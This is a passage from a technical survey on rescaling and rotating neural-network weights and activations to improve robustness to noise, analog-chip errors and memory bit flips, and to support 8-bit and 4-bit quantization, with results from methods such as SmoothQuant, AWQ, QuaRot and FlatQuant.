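In a deep network, balancing one neuron usually unbalances its neighbours, because a weight between two hidden layers is outgoing for one neuron and incoming for another. Baldi and colleagues prove that balancing neurons repeatedly in random order still converges to a single set of balanced weights, which doesn't depend on the order because the underlying minimization problem is strictly convex. Their theory also covers penalties that use other powers of the weights.

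Equalizing the sums of squares of a neuron's incoming and outgoing weights does not always give the best protection against noise in those weights. Suppose a neuron has an incoming weight of 1 and four outgoing weights of 0.5, each leading to a different output. Both sums of squares are 1, so the neuron is balanced. With absolute noise of variance s² and a positive input x, errors in the four outgoing weights add about 4s²x² to the total squared error, and errors in the incoming weight add s²x². Rescaling all five weights to about 0.71 leaves the function unchanged and reduces the total from 5s²x² to 4s²x². One should therefore balance the effects of the incoming and outgoing errors, which depend on the number of weights on each side and what they multiply.

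### The experiment

Stock and colleagues tested their rule on recurrent ReLU networks with 256 neurons. The task, context-dependent integration, is modelled on a neuroscience experiment. The network receives two noisy signals and a cue for which one matters, and it must add up that signal over time while ignoring the other.

They trained the networks by gradient descent for 1,600 steps with a penalty on the squared recurrent weights. They then balanced each network and compared it with the original while adding random noise to the hidden neurons' activities. Without noise, the two versions performed identically. As the noise increased, both got worse, but the balanced networks less so. They report the size of the gain only as a curve of relative loss.

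The experiment did not test noise in the weights, which can require the opposite rescaling. Rescaling a neuron to shrink its outgoing weights makes its activity larger. Errors in the activity then affect the network less, because they are multiplied by smaller weights, but errors in the outgoing weights affect it more, because they are multiplied by the larger activity.

Alexos, Domingo and Baldi report in *Improving Deep Learning Speed and Performance Through Synaptic Neural Balance* that balancing speeds up training and improves accuracy, even when data are scarce. These results are a reason to balance a network during training, but they don't show whether balancing makes it more robust to noise.

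### Why trained networks may have little left to gain

Most developers train networks with weight decay, which penalizes large weights. In its simplest form, it adds λ times the sum of squared weights to the loss. This already pushes each neuron towards balance. Every neuron is balanced at a minimum of the penalized loss, because otherwise a slight rescaling would reduce the penalty without affecting the network's performance. Stock and colleagues prove this for recurrent networks and a broad family of penalties.

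For a ReLU neuron, one can also work out how fast the imbalance disappears. Let D be the sum of its squared incoming weights minus the sum of its squared outgoing weights. The task loss L does not change when the neuron is rescaled, which implies that

Σ w_in · ∂L/∂w_in = Σ w_out · ∂L/∂w_out

With infinitely small training steps, the task loss changes the two sums of squares at equal rates, so it has no effect on D. Weight decay shrinks each sum in proportion to its size, which gives

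dD/dt = −4λD

The imbalance therefore decays exponentially. Without weight decay, λ is zero and D never changes, which is the conservation law mentioned earlier for linear networks. Weight decay may help explain why the paired matrices that Kim measured in public models were nearly equal in size.

In the context-dependent integration experiment, the imbalance stayed constant in networks trained without the penalty. Networks trained with the penalty moved towards balance, and their remaining imbalance was well below what Stock and colleagues found after randomly permuting the rows of the cost matrix.

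But weight decay balances a neuron only with respect to its own penalty, which usually sums J_ij², whereas sensitivity to noise depends on σ_j² J_ij². Suppose two neurons connect to each other with weights of 2, so they are already balanced under weight decay. If one neuron is always active and the other is active a quarter of the time, the two connections contribute 4 and 1 to the noise sensitivity. Balancing these contributions reduces the total from 5 to 4. This difference could explain why balancing still helped in the experiment, where the networks had already been trained with weight decay.

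Real training also takes steps of finite size on random batches of data, so the conservation law is only approximate. Baldi and colleagues note that gradient descent on the error alone generally doesn't end in balance, even from a balanced start. *Noise Balance and Stationary Distribution of Stochastic Gradient Descent* (2023) derives a "law of balance" and explains how the randomness of the batches affects the imbalance.

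A random step raises the average square of a weight by the step's variance, and *Noise Balance and Stationary Distribution of Stochastic Gradient Descent* includes this effect in the equations for the squared weights. In the two-weight network, the gradient for each weight is proportional to the other weight. The smaller weight therefore takes noisier steps and grows faster, which reduces the imbalance. This effect disappears if the network fits every example exactly, because the gradients are then zero on every batch.

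Batch noise evens out the noise in the gradients rather than the sums of squared weights. In the example with four outputs, it favours five equal weights if the output errors are independent and equally large. Equal weights are also the best setting against absolute noise in the weights.

### Noise on analog chips

Analog chips are the most direct practical case of noisy weights. They store each weight as the conductance of a memory cell and multiply by passing currents through the cells. The conductances are never exact and drift over time. *Robust Heterogeneous Analog-Digital Computing for Mixture-of-Experts Models with Theoretical Generalization Guarantees* (2026) uses a noise model in which the error in a weight depends on that weight and the largest weight.

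The largest weight matters because the cells in an array often share one scale, which maps that weight to the highest conductance. An outlier therefore does the same harm as in quantization, and a rotation can reduce that harm. For example, a suitable rotation halves the largest weight by turning the weights (8, 0, 0, 0) into (4, 4, 4, 4). If the noise had a fixed size and were independent for every weight, a rotation would not help, because it leaves the sum of the squared inputs unchanged.

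Karfakis and Gupta (2026), in *Enabling Retraining-Free Accurate Inference in Analog Compute in Memory Accelerators*, combined rotations with centering, which subtracts the average input before the analog multiplication and adds its precomputed contribution back digitally. Both changes are exact:

Wx = R_outᵀ (R_out W R_inᵀ) R_in (x − μ) + Wμ

R_in and R_out are rotations, μ is the average input, and the chip stores only the matrix in the first pair of brackets. The rotations reduced the ratio of the largest weight to the typical weight by a factor of 2.5 in ViT-B/16, an image classifier, and 2.9 in Qwen3-1.7B, a language model.

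The table shows accuracy in their simulations of two kinds of memory, ReRAM and phase-change memory. The settings differ between rows, so only comparisons within a row are meaningful. The retrained models come from earlier work that exposed networks to simulated noise during training.

| Model and setting | Unmodified | Rotated and centred | Retrained for noise | Ordinary digital |
|---|---|---|---|---|
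| ViT-B/16, ReRAM, 6-bit output converters | 37.4% | 82.9% | – | 84.5% |
| Phi-4 (14 billion weights), same setting | 27.0% | 72.2% | – | 74.4% |
| ResNet-50, phase-change memory, 8-bit | 61.3% | 73.7% | 74.7% | 76.1% |
| Phi-3-mini, 8-bit | 72.9% | 78.4% | 79.7% | 82.3% |
| Llama-3.2-1B, 8-bit | 36.4% | 42.8% | 45.5% | 49.4% |

The rotations produce these gains by reducing both the effect of noisy weights and the rounding error when the chip converts its outputs back to digital form. A test with 8-bit converters isolates the memory errors better because the rounding is finer. In that test, with the weights read five days after programming, the rotations raised ViT-B/16's accuracy from 24.8% to 82.9%. The benefit also depends on the amount of noise. At half the default level, the unmodified ViT-B/16 was already close to its digital accuracy.

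Two exact rotations can differ greatly in robustness. Some chips subtract a fixed reference from every output, which adds the same error to each output as the cells drift. Undoing an ordinary Hadamard rotation, whose entries all have the same size, can concentrate that shared error in one coordinate, turning (1, 1, 1, 1) into (2, 0, 0, 0). Karfakis and Gupta used a special form of the Hadamard rotation that leaves (1, 1, 1, 1) unchanged. With a fixed reference, ViT-B/16 scored 82.7% with the special form and 0.0% with the ordinary one.

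The chip's digital part must apply some of the rotations at run time, which adds less than 1% to the number of operations. Karfakis and Gupta also compared the method with NORA, an earlier method for analog chips that uses rescaling. NORA needs a separate scale for each column of the array and an input range that adjusts during use. The rotations came within 1.6 points of NORA with one scale per array and a fixed input range, and did better with separate column scales. Rescaling can therefore also work well on analog hardware if the chip has the extra circuitry.

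### Flipped memory bits

Errors in digital memory can also corrupt weights. Cosmic rays or low voltage occasionally flip a stored bit, and an attacker can sometimes flip chosen bits by repeatedly accessing neighbouring rows of memory, a technique called Rowhammer. In an 8-bit signed integer, flipping the top bit changes the stored value by 128, for example from 5 to −123.

Liu and Chen (2026), in *Rotated Robustness*, found that flipping one bit of one weight ruined Qwen2.5-7B, raising its perplexity from 6.13 to about 428,000. The damage was so severe because the weight multiplied an unusually large activation. They traced similar failures in a smaller model, OPT-125M, to an activation that reached about 6 while most of its neighbours stayed within 0.2 of zero.

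Their defence rotates the activations entering each layer and applies the inverse rotation to the stored weights. This leaves the layer's output unchanged, except for the error from rounding the rotated weights to 8 bits again. Spreading an activation of 6 over 512 coordinates leaves only about 0.27 in each, so no single weight multiplies the whole activation. The rotation preserves the sum of the squared activations, so flipping a bit in a randomly chosen weight causes the same average squared error in the output as before, apart from any change in the rounding step size. The rotation helps by replacing a few catastrophic errors with many small ones.

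Liu and Chen first flipped each bit with a probability of 0.03%, or about 15.7 million flips in Qwen2.5-7B. They counted a trial as a failure if perplexity rose above 100. The unprotected model failed in 3.4% of 1,000 trials, while the rotated one never failed and its perplexity never exceeded 8.43. Three other models failed only once or twice in 1,000 trials without protection, so their lack of failures after rotation is weak evidence that it lowered their failure rates. But their highest perplexities fell sharply, for example from 934 to 6.36 in Llama-2-7B.

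They then simulated an attacker who uses gradients to choose the most damaging bits to flip. The attacker could see the rotated weights but did not know the rotation. Without protection, 2 to 18 flips pushed perplexity above 100 across eight models. With the rotation, OPT-125M crossed that threshold at the 79th flip and Qwen2.5-0.5B at the 99th, while the other six models stayed below it after 100 flips. An ordinary Hadamard rotation did equally well on five models but failed earlier on the three smallest, after 40 to 80 flips.

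An attacker who knows the rotation can calculate how to reproduce the original one-bit error in the rotated weights. Reproducing the three errors that Liu and Chen tested took between 1,906 and 12,197 bit changes each. These counts apply only to those particular errors, and another attack on the rotated model might need far fewer changes.

The defence slowed prompt processing by 5.2–14.1% and token generation by 0.5–9.8% on an Nvidia H200 chip. It protects the weights of the linear layers but not the embeddings, the normalization gains or the scales used for rounding. One corrupted scale can alter a whole group of weights. Liu and Chen measured perplexity and accuracy on standard benchmarks, so it is unknown whether refusals of harmful requests survive bit flips equally well.

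## Rescaling channels before quantization

In the simplest form of quantization, a whole weight matrix shares one scale. With b bits, the step size is

Δ = max|w| / (2^(b−1) − 1)

With b = 8 bits, the denominator is 127. The computer stores the whole number nearest to w/Δ and multiplies it by Δ when it needs the weight. Rounding changes each weight by at most Δ/2, and if the errors are uniformly distributed over that range, their variance is Δ²/12. This resembles absolute noise, except that its size depends on the largest weight, so rescaling can shrink the noise itself.

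### Why one wide channel wipes out narrow ones

Much of the early work dealt with convolutional networks, which slide small filters over an image. Each filter produces one channel, which has its own incoming and outgoing weights, like a neuron, and can be rescaled the same way.

*Data-Free Quantization Through Weight Equalization and Bias Correction* (Nagel, van Baalen and colleagues, 2019) describes a layer in which one channel has weights between −128 and 128 and another has weights between −0.5 and 0.5. At 8 bits, the quantization step the two channels share is about 1.008. Every weight in the narrow channel is less than half a step from zero, so they all round to zero and the channel stops working.

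Giving each channel its own scale is one alternative to clipping the wide channel. *A White Paper on Neural Network Quantization* (Nagel, Amjad et al., 2021) describes this as increasingly common for weights, though not all commercial hardware supported it at the time.

Very uneven channels are common in MobileNetV2, a small image classifier designed for phones. Many of its layers are depthwise, with only nine weights per output channel, so the weight ranges vary more from channel to channel. Engineers also usually fold batch normalization into the weights before deployment. This multiplies each channel's weights by its learned gain and divides them by the standard deviation of its output, which can widen the differences between channels.

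### Cross-layer equalization

Nagel, van Baalen and colleagues used rescaling to even out the channels. Take one channel, and let r₁ be its largest incoming weight and r₂ its largest outgoing weight, ignoring signs. Divide the incoming weights and bias by s, and multiply the outgoing weights by s. The two ranges become r₁/s and s·r₂, which are equal when

s = √(r₁r₂) / r₂

Both ranges are then √(r₁r₂). If r₁ = 128 and r₂ = 0.5, then s = 16 and both ranges are 8.

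Suppose a second channel has the opposite ranges, r₁ = 0.5 and r₂ = 128. Before equalization, rounding sets the second channel's incoming weights and the first channel's outgoing weights to zero, so neither channel passes anything on. Setting s = 1/16 for the second channel makes both of its ranges 8, like the first channel's. All the weights then fit a grid with a step of about 0.063.

This choice of s is optimal by the measure Nagel and colleagues use. They define a channel's precision as its range divided by the largest range in the matrix. They multiply each channel's precision in the first matrix by its precision in the second, and maximize the sum of these products. Rescaling can't change r₁r₂ for any channel, so the only way to raise the sum is to reduce R₁R₂, the product of the two matrices' largest ranges. R₁R₂ can't be smaller than the largest r₁r₂ of any channel, and equalization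 reaches that limit.

Channels can still have different ranges after equalization. A third channel with r₁ = r₂ = 0.5 is already equalized, so its ranges stay at 0.5 while the others have ranges of 8. Its weights now reach about eight steps on either side of zero, which is much better than none but still coarse.

This method resembles balancing the sums of squares, as in the previous section, but it balances the largest weights because they set the quantization step. In deeper networks, Nagel and colleagues repeat it over pairs of neighbouring layers until the ranges stop changing. They apply it only within residual blocks, because the skip connections between blocks carry the same channels to several places.

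### What equalization achieved on MobileNetV2

The table shows their results on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, with weights and activations at 8 bits. Each row marked "plus" adds one step to the row above it. Bias correction estimates how far rounding has shifted each channel's average output and subtracts that shift from the bias.

| Version of MobileNetV2 | Full precision | 8 bits |
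|---|---|---|
| Original | 71.72% | 0.12% |
| ReLU6 replaced with ReLU | 71.70% | 0.11% |
| Plus equalization | 71.70% | 69.91% |
| Plus bias absorption | 71.57% | 70.92% |
| Plus bias correction | 71.57% | 71.19% |
| Original with a scale per channel | 71.72% | 70.65% |
| Original, weights clipped at ±15, with bias correction | 71.15% | 70.43% |

Equalization raised accuracy from chance to within two points of full precision, without data or retraining. But the last row shows that clipping and bias correction, which do not use a symmetry, worked about as well on this network. Bias correction alone brought the original network to 52.02% accuracy.

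The benefit also depends on how uneven the channels are. ResNet18, a larger and more conventional classifier, already scored 69.2% at 8 bits without the method, and the full method raised this to 69.7%, its full-precision accuracy. At 6 bits, the full method raised accuracy from 63.8% to 66.3%, while using a separate scale for each channel gave 67.5%.

These results date from when many chips allowed only one scale per matrix. Giving each channel or small group of weights its own scale has since removed much of the need for equalization.

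### Hidden costs

ReLU6, the activation function in MobileNetV2, works like ReLU but caps its output at 6. The cap breaks the rescaling symmetry. If a channel's input is 32, ReLU6 returns 6, but if the input is first divided by 16, ReLU6 returns 2, and multiplying by 16 afterwards gives 32. An exact rescaling would need a different cap for each channel, which complicates the hardware, so Nagel and colleagues replaced ReLU6 with ordinary ReLU.

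The replacement lowered their accuracy by only 0.02 points, but Oh, Lee and colleagues (2020) reported much larger losses in *Weight Equalizing Shift Scaler-Coupled Post-training Quantization*. On their pretrained models, it reduced the accuracy of MobileNet v1 from 70.60% to 55.45% and that of v2 from 71.87% to 64.90%, before any rounding. They suggest that the loss depends on how the original model was trained. Even after they fine-tuned the altered networks for 40 epochs, equalization gave at best 67.52% for v1 and 69.12% for v2 at 8 bits.

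Their own method reached 69.78% and 70.96% without replacing ReLU6. It multiplies each channel's weights by a power of two before rounding and undoes this immediately after the layer's multiplication, so the activation function and the next layer stay the same. In effect, this gives each channel its own scale using only 4 extra bits per channel.

Equalization can also enlarge biases and activations. In the example above, the second channel has s = 1/16, so its bias and activations become 16 times larger. If the layer's activations also share a scale, this channel's larger range may make the quantization grid coarser for the other channels.

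Bias absorption reduces this problem by moving part of a large bias into the next layer. It relies on the identity

ReLU(z − c) = ReLU(z) − c

which holds when z is at least c and c is not negative. One can then subtract c from the bias and add its effect back in the next layer's bias. Nagel and colleagues set c three standard deviations below the channel's average input, or at zero if that is higher. If the inputs are normally distributed, the identity holds for about 99.865% of them. Absorption is therefore not strictly function-preserving, which explains the small loss at full precision in the table.

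*A Data and Compute Efficient Design for Limited-Resources Deep Learning* (Mohamed, Cesa and colleagues, 2020) applied equalization and absorption to a MobileNetV2 that detects cancer in tissue images. Its accuracy fell only from 84.67% to 84.32% at 8 bits. The paper did not report results without equalization, so this doesn't show how much equalization contributed.

### RepVGG: when an equivalent form rounds badly

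RepVGG is an image classifier that uses a function-preserving change to run faster after training. During training, each block has three parallel branches: a 3×3 filter, a 1×1 filter and a direct copy of the input, each with its own batch normalization. After training, all three branches are linear, so an engineer can add them into a single 3×3 filter without changing the network's output.

RepVGG can lose much of its accuracy when its values are rounded. *Make RepVGG Greater Again* (Chu, Li and Zhang, 2022) reports that 8-bit quantization reduced the accuracy of the smallest version, A0, from 72.4% to 52.2%, and that of the larger B1 from 78.4% to 3.4%. *Re-parameterizing Your Optimizers rather than Architectures* reports 54.55% accuracy for B1 with another simple quantizer, so the size of the loss depends heavily on the rounding method.

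*Re-parameterizing Your Optimizers rather than Architectures* (2022) attributes the accuracy loss from quantization to merging the branches. In one layer of B1, the standard deviation of the 3×3 weights rose from 0.0131 to 0.0176 when batch normalization was folded in, and to 0.0236 when the other branches were added. Most of the second increase was at the centre of the filter, where the two smaller branches contribute. A network with the same final structure, but trained without branches, had a standard deviation of 0.0066 and still reached 75.89% accuracy at 8 bits.

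Chu and colleagues found no outliers in the merged weights of the standard A0 model, and traced its low 8-bit accuracy to a special form of weight decay that enlarged the activations. With ordinary weight decay, 8-bit accuracy rose to 61.6%, but some merged weights became very large, with one reaching 1,477. This happens when a channel entering the copy branch is almost always zero. Batch normalization divides by the channel's tiny standard deviation, and merging the branches puts the resulting factor into the filter.

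Neither work compares the accuracy of the merged and unmerged forms after rounding, which would isolate the effect of merging. Chu and colleagues note that leaving the branches separate would add rounding errors. RepVGG therefore shows that a function-preserving change can produce weights that are hard to round, but not that the unmerged network would have done better. To fix the problem, Chu and colleagues changed the architecture before training, removing two of the batch normalizations and adding one after the branches meet. The new A0 scored 72.2% at full precision and 70.4% at 8 bits.

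### Scaling between activations and weights

In large language models, activations are usually harder to round than weights. *SmoothQuant* (Xiao, Lin and colleagues, 2022) found that a few activation channels are about 100 times larger than most others, and these are the same channels for every token. If all channels share one scale, an ordinary channel may have only two or three grid points left.

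Giving each token its own scale doesn't help, because every token contains the outliers. In OPT-66B, rounding the activations to 8 bits with a scale per token reduced average accuracy on four benchmarks from 69.5% to 32.9%. A scale per channel kept accuracy at 69.4%, but it does not suit fast integer hardware. A layer multiplies each activation channel by a weight and adds up the results. The hardware can apply one scale to the sum, but with separate channel scales it would have to rescale every term before adding.

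SmoothQuant gets a similar effect by rescaling. For activations X and weights W, it uses the identity

XW = (X · diag(s)⁻¹)(diag(s) · W)

Rescaling divides activation channel j by s_j and multiplies the matching weights by s_j. The division usually merges into the preceding layer's parameters, such as the gains of a normalization layer, so it takes no extra time. Rescaling also works in models with GELU or SiLU, because the scaling doesn't have to pass through the activation function.

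The factors are

s_j = max|X_j|^α / max|W_j|^(1−α)

With α = 0.5, this is cross-layer equalization with the activation range in place of r₁. Suppose two channels have activations of up to 64 and 1, and both have weights of up to 0.25. The factors are 16 and 2, and the activation and weight ranges both become 4 and 0.5. The activations are now easier to quantize because they differ by a factor of 8 instead of 64, but the weights are harder to quantize because they were equal and now also differ by a factor of 8.

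Moving all of the activations' outlier scale into the weights fails, because the weights then have the outliers. Xiao and colleagues found that setting α, which controls how much is moved, to 0.5 worked well for the OPT and BLOOM models, while GLM-130B, which has more outliers, needed 0.75. With both weights and activations at 8 bits, the method preserved the accuracy of models with up to 530 billion weights and roughly halved their memory use. Xiao and colleagues estimated the activation ranges from 512 sentences of ordinary training text. They tested the models on standard benchmarks but did not test refusals.

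*AWQ* (2023) uses the same scaling when only the weights are quantized to few bits. It protects the weights that multiply large activations, because errors in those weights change the output most. A rounding error e in a weight that multiplies an activation x causes an output error of e·x. Multiplying the weight by s and dividing the activation by s changes this to about e·x/s, as long as the quantization step shared by the weights stays about the same.

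Doubling the weights in the most important 1% of channels reduced perplexity from 23.54 to 11.92. Larger factors did worse because the enlarged weights made the quantization step coarser for the other channels. *AWQ* therefore searches for the factors that change each layer's output the least.

Activation size is a better guide than weight size to which channels need protecting. The survey *Transforms for LLM Quantization* (Jokar, 2026) describes a test in which *AWQ* kept up to 1% of the channels of a 3-bit OPT-6.7B at 16 bits. Choosing those channels by activation size reduced perplexity from 23.5 to 11.4, while choosing them by weight size reduced it only to 22.4.

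### Scaling alone at four bits

SmoothQuant breaks down when both weights and activations have only 4 bits on an ordinary integer grid. In figures that Jokar compiles, it raised the perplexity of Llama-2-7B from 5.47 to 83.12, and that of Llama-3-8B from 6.14 to 210.19. The numbers come from the developers of FlatQuant, a competing method, who had a reason to favour their own results. But the gap is very large, and the rotations of *QuaRot* gave 8.56 on Llama-2-7B with the same plain rounding. Learning the scales, shifts and clipping limits by gradient descent reduced SmoothQuant's perplexity only to 14.74.

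Jokar attributes the failure to the same invariant that limits equalization. Scaling cannot change the product of a channel's largest activation and largest weight, so it can only move an outlier between activations and weights. The worst case is the input to the "down" matrix in feed-forward layers, where some activations are about a thousand times the median. A factor large enough to remove these outliers creates equally troublesome ones in the weights.

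Scaling alone works better when the activations stay at 16 bits. In the survey's figures, Llama-2-7B quantized with *AWQ* had a perplexity of 6.15 with 4-bit weights and 24.0 with 3-bit weights. The 3-bit test used one scale per channel, though, and using a separate scale for each smaller group of weights would probably have reduced the increase.

Newer chips support 4-bit floating-point formats in which small blocks of numbers share a scale, so an outlier can harm only its own block. MXFP4 uses blocks of 32 and restricts the scale to powers of two, while NVFP4 uses blocks of 16 and a finer scale. The table gives average accuracy on four benchmarks for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with 4-bit weights and activations, again from Jokar's survey. GPTQ is a rounding method that adjusts the weights not yet rounded to compensate for earlier rounding errors.

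| Method | MXFP4 | NVFP4 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain rounding | 69.32% | 74.73% |
| SmoothQuant | 70.30% | 75.70% |
| GPTQ | 70.62% | 75.72% |
| 16-bit model | 78.93% | 78.93% |

Scaling no longer fails here, but it improves on plain rounding by only about one point. *Benchmarking Post-Training Quantization of Large Language Models under Microscaling Floating Point Formats* (2026) found that error compensation such as GPTQ consistently outperformed SmoothQuant and *AWQ*, except on this same model with 4-bit weights and activations. It suggests that scaling whole channels is too coarse to handle differences inside a block.

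*Scale-QLoRA* (2026) identifies a more specific problem for *AWQ* in formats with power-of-two scales. Each block of weights spans 32 input channels, and *AWQ* gives each channel a different factor, which can widen the range inside the block. On nine matrices from a DeepSeek model, such factors raised the error in the weights to 1.79 times that of plain rounding, while a single factor for each block left it almost unchanged. The comparison is somewhat unfair to *AWQ*, which is designed to reduce the error in the output even if that means larger errors in some weights. *Scale-QLoRA* still concludes that *AWQ* has little left to gain in these formats.

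Some released models still use scaling. Jokar's examples include Qwen3-32B-AWQ, which has 4-bit weights. Other large models don't use it. OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b keeps its most sensitive parts at higher precision, and Moonshot also trained Kimi K2 Thinking with simulated rounding. Several research methods that quantize activations now combine scaling with other steps. *A Comprehensive Evaluation on Quantization Techniques for Large Language Models* (2025) lists QServe, OSTQuant and FlatQuant, which combine scaling with rotation and then round with GPTQ.

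## Rotating hidden activations before quantization

A rotation mixes channels, so it can spread one large value over many coordinates and leave none of them very large. Scaling a channel can only move an outlier between the activations and the weights. Most methods that quantize both the weights and activations of a language model to 4-bit integers rely on some kind of channel mixing.

### What outliers cost

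*DuQuant++* (Lin, Jia and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of outlier in language-model activations. Normal outliers occur in the same channels for every token, like those SmoothQuant targets. Massive outliers are much larger but affect only a few tokens, and are especially troublesome at the input to the "down" matrix in feed-forward layers.

Clipping outliers doesn't solve the problem, because the model depends on them. Jokar cites work by Tim Dettmers and colleagues in which zeroing the outlier channels did far more harm than zeroing the same number of random ones.

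The crest factor measures how badly an outlier affects its group. It is the group's largest absolute value divided by its root mean square. It equals 1 when all the numbers have the same size and √d when only one of d numbers is nonzero. Under a shared scale, doubling the crest factor doubles the step size relative to a typical value, which reduces precision by about one bit. A crest factor of 8 therefore means a loss of nearly three bits, which is tolerable on an 8-bit grid but not on a 4-bit one.

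### Inserting a map and cancelling it

Let each row of X hold the activations for one token, and let W be a layer's weights, so that the layer computes Y = XWᵀ. For any invertible matrix T,

Y = (XTᵀ)(WT⁻¹)ᵀ

The second bracket equals (Tᵀ)⁻¹Wᵀ, so Tᵀ cancels with its inverse. Channel scaling is the special case where T is diagonal. Rounding the two brackets separately breaks the equality, so a good choice of T can make the rounded layer more accurate.

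An engineer can compute WT⁻¹ once and store it. The activations change with every input, so XTᵀ adds computation at inference unless the engineer can merge T into earlier weights. The table applies this to a typical transformer with RMSNorm, RoPE and SwiGLU.

| Place | What the stored weights can absorb | What must run for every token |
|---|---|---|
| Residual stream | One rotation for the whole network | Nothing |
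| Values within an attention head | Any invertible matrix | Nothing |
| Queries and keys | Scaled planar rotations, before RoPE | Any rotation that mixes the RoPE pairs |
| Input to the "down" matrix | Channel scaling, through the "up" matrix | Any rotation |

How much computation T adds at run time depends on its structure. Multiplying 4,096 activations by an arbitrary matrix takes 16.8 million multiplications per token, as many as a full layer of that size. A Hadamard rotation takes only 49,152 additions and subtractions, because a fast algorithm combines the numbers in pairs over 12 rounds.

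### A Hadamard rotation by hand

The Hadamard rotation of four numbers adds them up with four different patterns of signs and halves each total. Applied to (8, 1, 1, 1), it gives

(8 + 1 + 1 + 1)/2 = 5.5

(8 − 1 + 1 − 1)/2 = 3.5

(8 + 1 − 1 − 1)/2 = 3.5

(8 − 1 − 1 + 1)/2 = 3.5

The squares of the entries add up to 67 both before and after the rotation, so the vector's length is unchanged. On the symmetric 4-bit grid that *QuaRot* uses, the step size is the largest absolute value divided by 7, so it falls from 8/7 (1.14) to 5.5/7 (0.79). If rounding errors are uniformly distributed, their variance falls by just over half.

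A finer step reduces the average error, but not the error for every vector. The original vector happens to round well, since each 1 becomes 1.14, and its total squared error is only 0.06. After rotation, each 3.5 becomes 3.14, and the total rises to 0.38. For (8, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5), all three small numbers round to zero without rotation, and rotating reduces the total squared error from 0.75 to 0.31.

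### How flat a rotation can make a vector

A fixed Hadamard rotation can concentrate a flat vector in one coordinate, as with the shared errors on analog chips, so it isn't guaranteed to reduce extreme values. Quantization methods therefore usually flip the signs of randomly chosen coordinates first. Each rotated coordinate is then a sum of the original numbers with random signs, divided by √d. Positive and negative terms tend to cancel, so very large sums are about as rare as extreme values of a normal distribution.

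For any starting vector, the expected crest factor after such a rotation is at most

√(2 ln(2d))

The worst possible crest factor therefore drops from √d to the order of √(log d), or from 64 to about 4.2 with 4,096 coordinates. This requires no data and no knowledge of where the outliers are.

Before rotation, real activations have crest factors below the worst case. In one layer of TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion weights, Jokar measured a drop in crest factor from 28 to 5 after rotation, a gain of about 2.5 bits. Rotation helps small groups less, because a group of 32 numbers can't have a crest factor above 5.7. Even for a group that starts at that limit, the bound guarantees an average gain of only about one bit.

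### Four methods

The table compares four methods for quantizing both weights and activations.

| Method | What it fixes | What it learns | What runs for every token |
|---|---|---|---|
| QuaRot | All rotations, as Hadamard matrices | No rotations | Hadamard rotations of queries and keys, across attention heads, and before the "down" matrix |
| SpinQuant | The run-time rotations | Two kinds of rotation that merge into the weights | Hadamard rotations of queries and keys, and before the "down" matrix |
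| FlatQuant | The form of each map | Invertible maps, channel scales and clipping limits | Five of the learned maps |
| FPTQuant | The rotation before the "down" matrix | A residual rotation, maps for values, queries and keys, and channel scales | A Hadamard rotation before the "down" matrix and one scale per token |

QuaRot is the simplest to apply. Rotating Llama-2-70B took five minutes on one GPU, and rounding the weights with GPTQ took another two hours. SpinQuant reports that different random Hadamard rotations gave very different accuracy, so it trains the mergeable rotations on the model's ordinary next-token loss.

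FlatQuant's maps don't have to be rotations. Each is a Kronecker product of two smaller matrices, so it needs little storage and computation. For example, two 64×64 matrices contain 8,192 numbers but together act on all 4,096 activations. The freedom to use other maps matters because quantization error also depends on how well the dominant directions of the weights and activations align. According to results that Jokar summarizes, rotations can't change this alignment, but other invertible maps can.

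FPTQuant, by van Breugel and colleagues, merges as much of its transformation as possible into the stored weights. Its one unusual run-time step evens out differences in size between tokens' residual vectors. RMSNorm already computes each vector's size, so FPTQuant also divides the residual stream by it and rescales each block's output to match. The final RMSNorm removes the accumulated factor. The model's outputs stay the same before rounding.

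Van Breugel and colleagues also tested whether the methods preserve the model's function. They added random noise to the parameters of each transform, while keeping constraints such as orthogonality, and ran the models without rounding. SpinQuant and FPTQuant gave the same perplexity at every noise level. FlatQuant had floating-point errors once the noise was large. OSTQuant, which combines rotation and scaling, got much worse because it is not strictly function-preserving.

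A learned transform can overfit even though it doesn't change the model's output before rounding, because with enough adjustable parameters, training can fit the rounding errors to the training text. Van Breugel and colleagues found that training the rounded model to match the original model's full output probabilities generalized better than training it to predict the next token.

### Accuracy and speed at four bits

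Van Breugel and colleagues compared the methods under the same training budget. They used 4 bits for weights, activations, and the key-value cache, and set the activation scales in advance. Each entry gives perplexity, then average accuracy on six common-sense tests.

| Method | Llama-3.2-3B Instruct | Llama-3-8B | Qwen-2.5-32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit model | 10.48 / 65.6% | 5.75 / 73.3% | 4.67 / 75.3% |
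| No transform, ranges trained | 59.06 / 31.2% | 543 / 30.0% | 26.42 / 36.9% |
| QuaRot, ranges trained | 12.81 / 54.4% | 19.72 / 42.8% | 7.51 / 68.0% |
| SpinQuant | 12.71 / 54.9% | 11.04 / 54.6% | 7.59 / 69.1% |
| FlatQuant | 11.38 / 61.0% | 9.55 / 61.4% | 6.57 / 73.1% |
| FPTQuant | 11.71 / 59.5% | 9.74 / 53.0% | 6.24 / 72.9% |

Every transform greatly improved models that were nearly useless without one, but accuracy losses remained large on the two smaller models. FlatQuant was the most accurate in five of the six comparisons, even though the developers of a rival method ran the test.

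Fixing the scales in advance makes the task much harder. On Llama-2-7B, all these methods failed, with perplexities between 106 and 1,218. When the model computed a new scale for each token, FPTQuant reached 5.97, close to the 16-bit model's 5.47. The FlatQuant paper reported 5.79 for FlatQuant, 6.14 for SpinQuant and 8.56 for QuaRot in the same setting.

Part of the difference between methods comes from steps other than the transform. In FlatQuant's tests, Llama-3-8B had a perplexity of 1,266.60 with no transform and 8.50 with the learned maps alone. Adding channel scales reduced it to 7.95, and then adding learned clipping limits reduced it to 6.98. Error compensation also provides some of the same benefit as a good transform. On Llama-2-7B, switching from plain rounding to GPTQ lowered QuaRot's perplexity from 8.56 to 6.10, but FlatQuant's only from 5.79 to 5.78. A fair comparison of rotations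 should therefore use the same rounding method for each.

Scaling channels before rotating them can help where outliers are extreme. *Trainable Smooth-Rotation Transforms with Learned Channel Scales for LLM Quantization* (Czakó, Kertész and Szénási, 2026) tested this method, called SmoothRot, on the down-projection layers of LLaMA-3.2-1B. SmoothRot had lower error than rotation alone in the five blocks with the worst outliers, but higher error in the other eleven because rare spikes made its scale factors too large. Learning the factors reduced the average error of these layers by 20%, and every layer then had lower error than with rotation alone. The paper measured only the error in each layer's output, not the effect on the model's predictions.

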